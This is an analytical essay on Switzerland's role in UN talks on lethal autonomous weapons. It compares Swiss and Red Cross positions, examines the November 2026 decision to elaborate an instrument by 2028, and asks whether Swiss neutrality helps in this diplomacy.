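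The government later also asked for new rules. In December 2021 its delegation spoke for 16 states that were deeply "disappointed" by the lack of progress (FDFA, 2021). Three months later it presented a joint paper stating that people must decide on the use of force and remain accountable for it (FDFA, 2022). This is closer to what foraus wanted, but dozens of other governments moved in the same direction, so the blog post probably had little influence.

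Switzerland's current position is that some autonomous weapons should be banned and the rest regulated. FDFA's *Views of Switzerland on "lethal autonomous weapons systems"* (2024) calls for a ban on weapons that are too unpredictable, whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires, or that armies cannot otherwise use lawfully. Other autonomous weapons would be subject to rules on human control and on where and how armies may use them. FDFA's *Conventional weapons* adds to the proposed ban weapons whose consequences cannot be traced to a responsible commander.

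The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) goes further and asks for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on all autonomous weapons that target people (ICRC, 2026). The table shows how the two positions would apply to a reliable drone that chooses its own targets.

| The drone attacks | Red Cross position | Swiss position |
|---|---|---|
| A tank | Allowed, with limits on time, area and supervision | Allowed, with human control and other limits |
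| A civilian bus temporarily carrying soldiers | Prohibited | No automatic ban; depends on the circumstances |
| Soldiers on foot | Prohibited | No automatic ban; depends on the circumstances |

A tank is always a military object, but a bus used by the military may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time a drone strikes it. Attacks on people are the most important case, because soldiers can surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and it is then illegal to attack them. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law. It also warns that police forces, armed groups or terrorists could get hold of such weapons.

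The Swiss position is easier for armies to accept because it would allow a future system that can recognise surrender. Much of what it would ban is already illegal to use, but a treaty could also stop companies from developing such weapons. The Red Cross rule is simpler to apply because an inspector can check whether a weapon is designed to attack people without predicting how it will behave in every battle.

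The term "human control" is also vague. It could mean that an officer approves each attack, or only that an officer sets the area and the time limit and leaves the rest to the weapon. Switzerland says people can exercise control over a weapon's whole life cycle, including its design. That is reasonable up to a point, since a well-tested weapon is easier to control. But a government could use it to argue that careful programming years earlier was enough. The GCSP's *Submission on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* calls the lack of clarity one of the biggest obstacles to effective rules. It also points out that human control may conflict with the desire for speed, one of the main reasons armies want autonomy.

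The experts' draft from July 2026 dealt with some of this. It included specific measures for human judgement and control, and required tests in realistic and varied conditions. It didn't ban weapons that target people, and it no longer included an earlier rule limiting attacks to objects such as tanks. The ICRC still considered the draft good enough to start negotiating a binding treaty in 2027.

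### The decision of 21 November

The parties met from 16 November to decide what to do with the draft. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Julien Thöni, a Swiss ambassador, was due to preside and had begun private consultations in October with Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty.

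| | Seven countries' proposal | Schialer's draft | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate | Negotiate | "Elaborate" an instrument |
| Result | Draft protocol | Draft protocol | Legal force left open |
| Deadline | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |

The seven were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. If a two-thirds majority had been enough, 86 of them could have started negotiations, and the supporters would probably have reached that number.

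Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Red Cross called it a failure to launch negotiations (ICRC, 2026). Both descriptions are fair, because governments now have a deadline and a task more specific than discussion, but any one of them can still block the outcome, and it may not be binding.

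Reto Wollenmann, the Swiss foreign ministry's senior adviser on AI and international security, seems to have helped find the compromise. WOZ reports that on the first evening he showed his Peruvian colleague a paragraph that would allow negotiations and let states decide later whether the agreement would be legally or only politically binding. He then took the idea to the American and Russian representatives.

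The final decision also left that question open, which is better evidence of influence than attending a conference. It isn't conclusive, because anyone looking for a compromise between a binding treaty and voluntary guidelines might have had the same idea. The final wording was also weaker than his, since it did not include the word "negotiate".

Wollenmann had explained the reasoning behind such compromises in January 2023, saying in Swissinfo's *'We don't want killer robots'* that a treaty without the major powers would be merely symbolic. Switzerland made a similar choice in the talks on the Council of Europe's AI Convention, where it backed lighter company rules that Washington could accept.

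The history of landmines suggests that he was too pessimistic. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban, which other governments negotiated outside the convention. More than 160 countries did join, and many destroyed their stocks. But after the invasion of Ukraine, several of Russia's neighbours left the ban because Russia was not bound by it. Armies may be even less willing to give up autonomous weapons if their enemies keep them, because speed could decide who wins.

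Supporters of a treaty could try the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In October, 163 countries voted in a committee there to have the convention's parties move to negotiations, while five voted against and nine abstained. Switzerland prefers to stay with the convention because the major military powers belong to it. That is a reasonable choice until 2028, but if the parties then fail to agree on anything, it will be hard to justify staying another two years.

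### Does neutrality help?

Fischer and Wenger made their proposal in 2019, when Switzerland's claim to be a neutral host was easier to defend. In 2022, the country adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia. Swiss neutrality means staying out of wars between other countries and giving neither side military help, but it doesn't require Switzerland to treat everyone alike in trade or diplomacy. Moscow nevertheless responded that Switzerland was no longer neutral and refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Russia.

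Russia continued to deal with Swiss diplomats, though. It was among the parties that Thöni had to consult, and Wollenmann could still approach its representative at a reception. In the same week, Russia tried to prevent observers such as the EU from speaking. Switzerland is a party to the convention and the EU is not, so the difference in treatment may not be due to Swiss neutrality.

Countries that aren't neutral have also brought governments together on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea, both American allies, hosted the first summit on its responsible use in February 2023, and the GCSP organised a panel on swarms there, according to the GCSP's *The Geneva Process on AI Principles*. Peru supplied the draft mandate in Geneva. Patience and good contacts seem to matter at least as much as neutrality, and Switzerland has both because so many diplomats work in Geneva.

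Neutrality helps least with the proposed research hub. The hub would need advanced chips designed in the United States, and American export controls limit what Chinese organisations may do with them. Switzerland has its own controls on technology with military uses, which it coordinates largely with Western countries. A Chinese laboratory could therefore hardly be an equal partner, even if the hub's founding document gave it equal status.

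Being outside the Western alliances can even reduce Switzerland's access to advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration left it off a list of 18 close partners that could buy them almost without limits. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May, before companies had to comply, but the episode showed that the US didn't automatically treat Switzerland as one of its closest partners. Russia could come to see Switzerland as too close to the West while the US still denies it the access it gives those partners.

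A neutral host is more likely to succeed where nobody has to share sensitive technology. According to the FDFA, the government already supports developing standard tests for whether a weapon complies with international law. Rival armies could use the same tests without showing each other their weapons. But each army would still be testing its own weapons, so a Swiss institute that wanted to build on this would next have to find a way for outsiders to trust the results.
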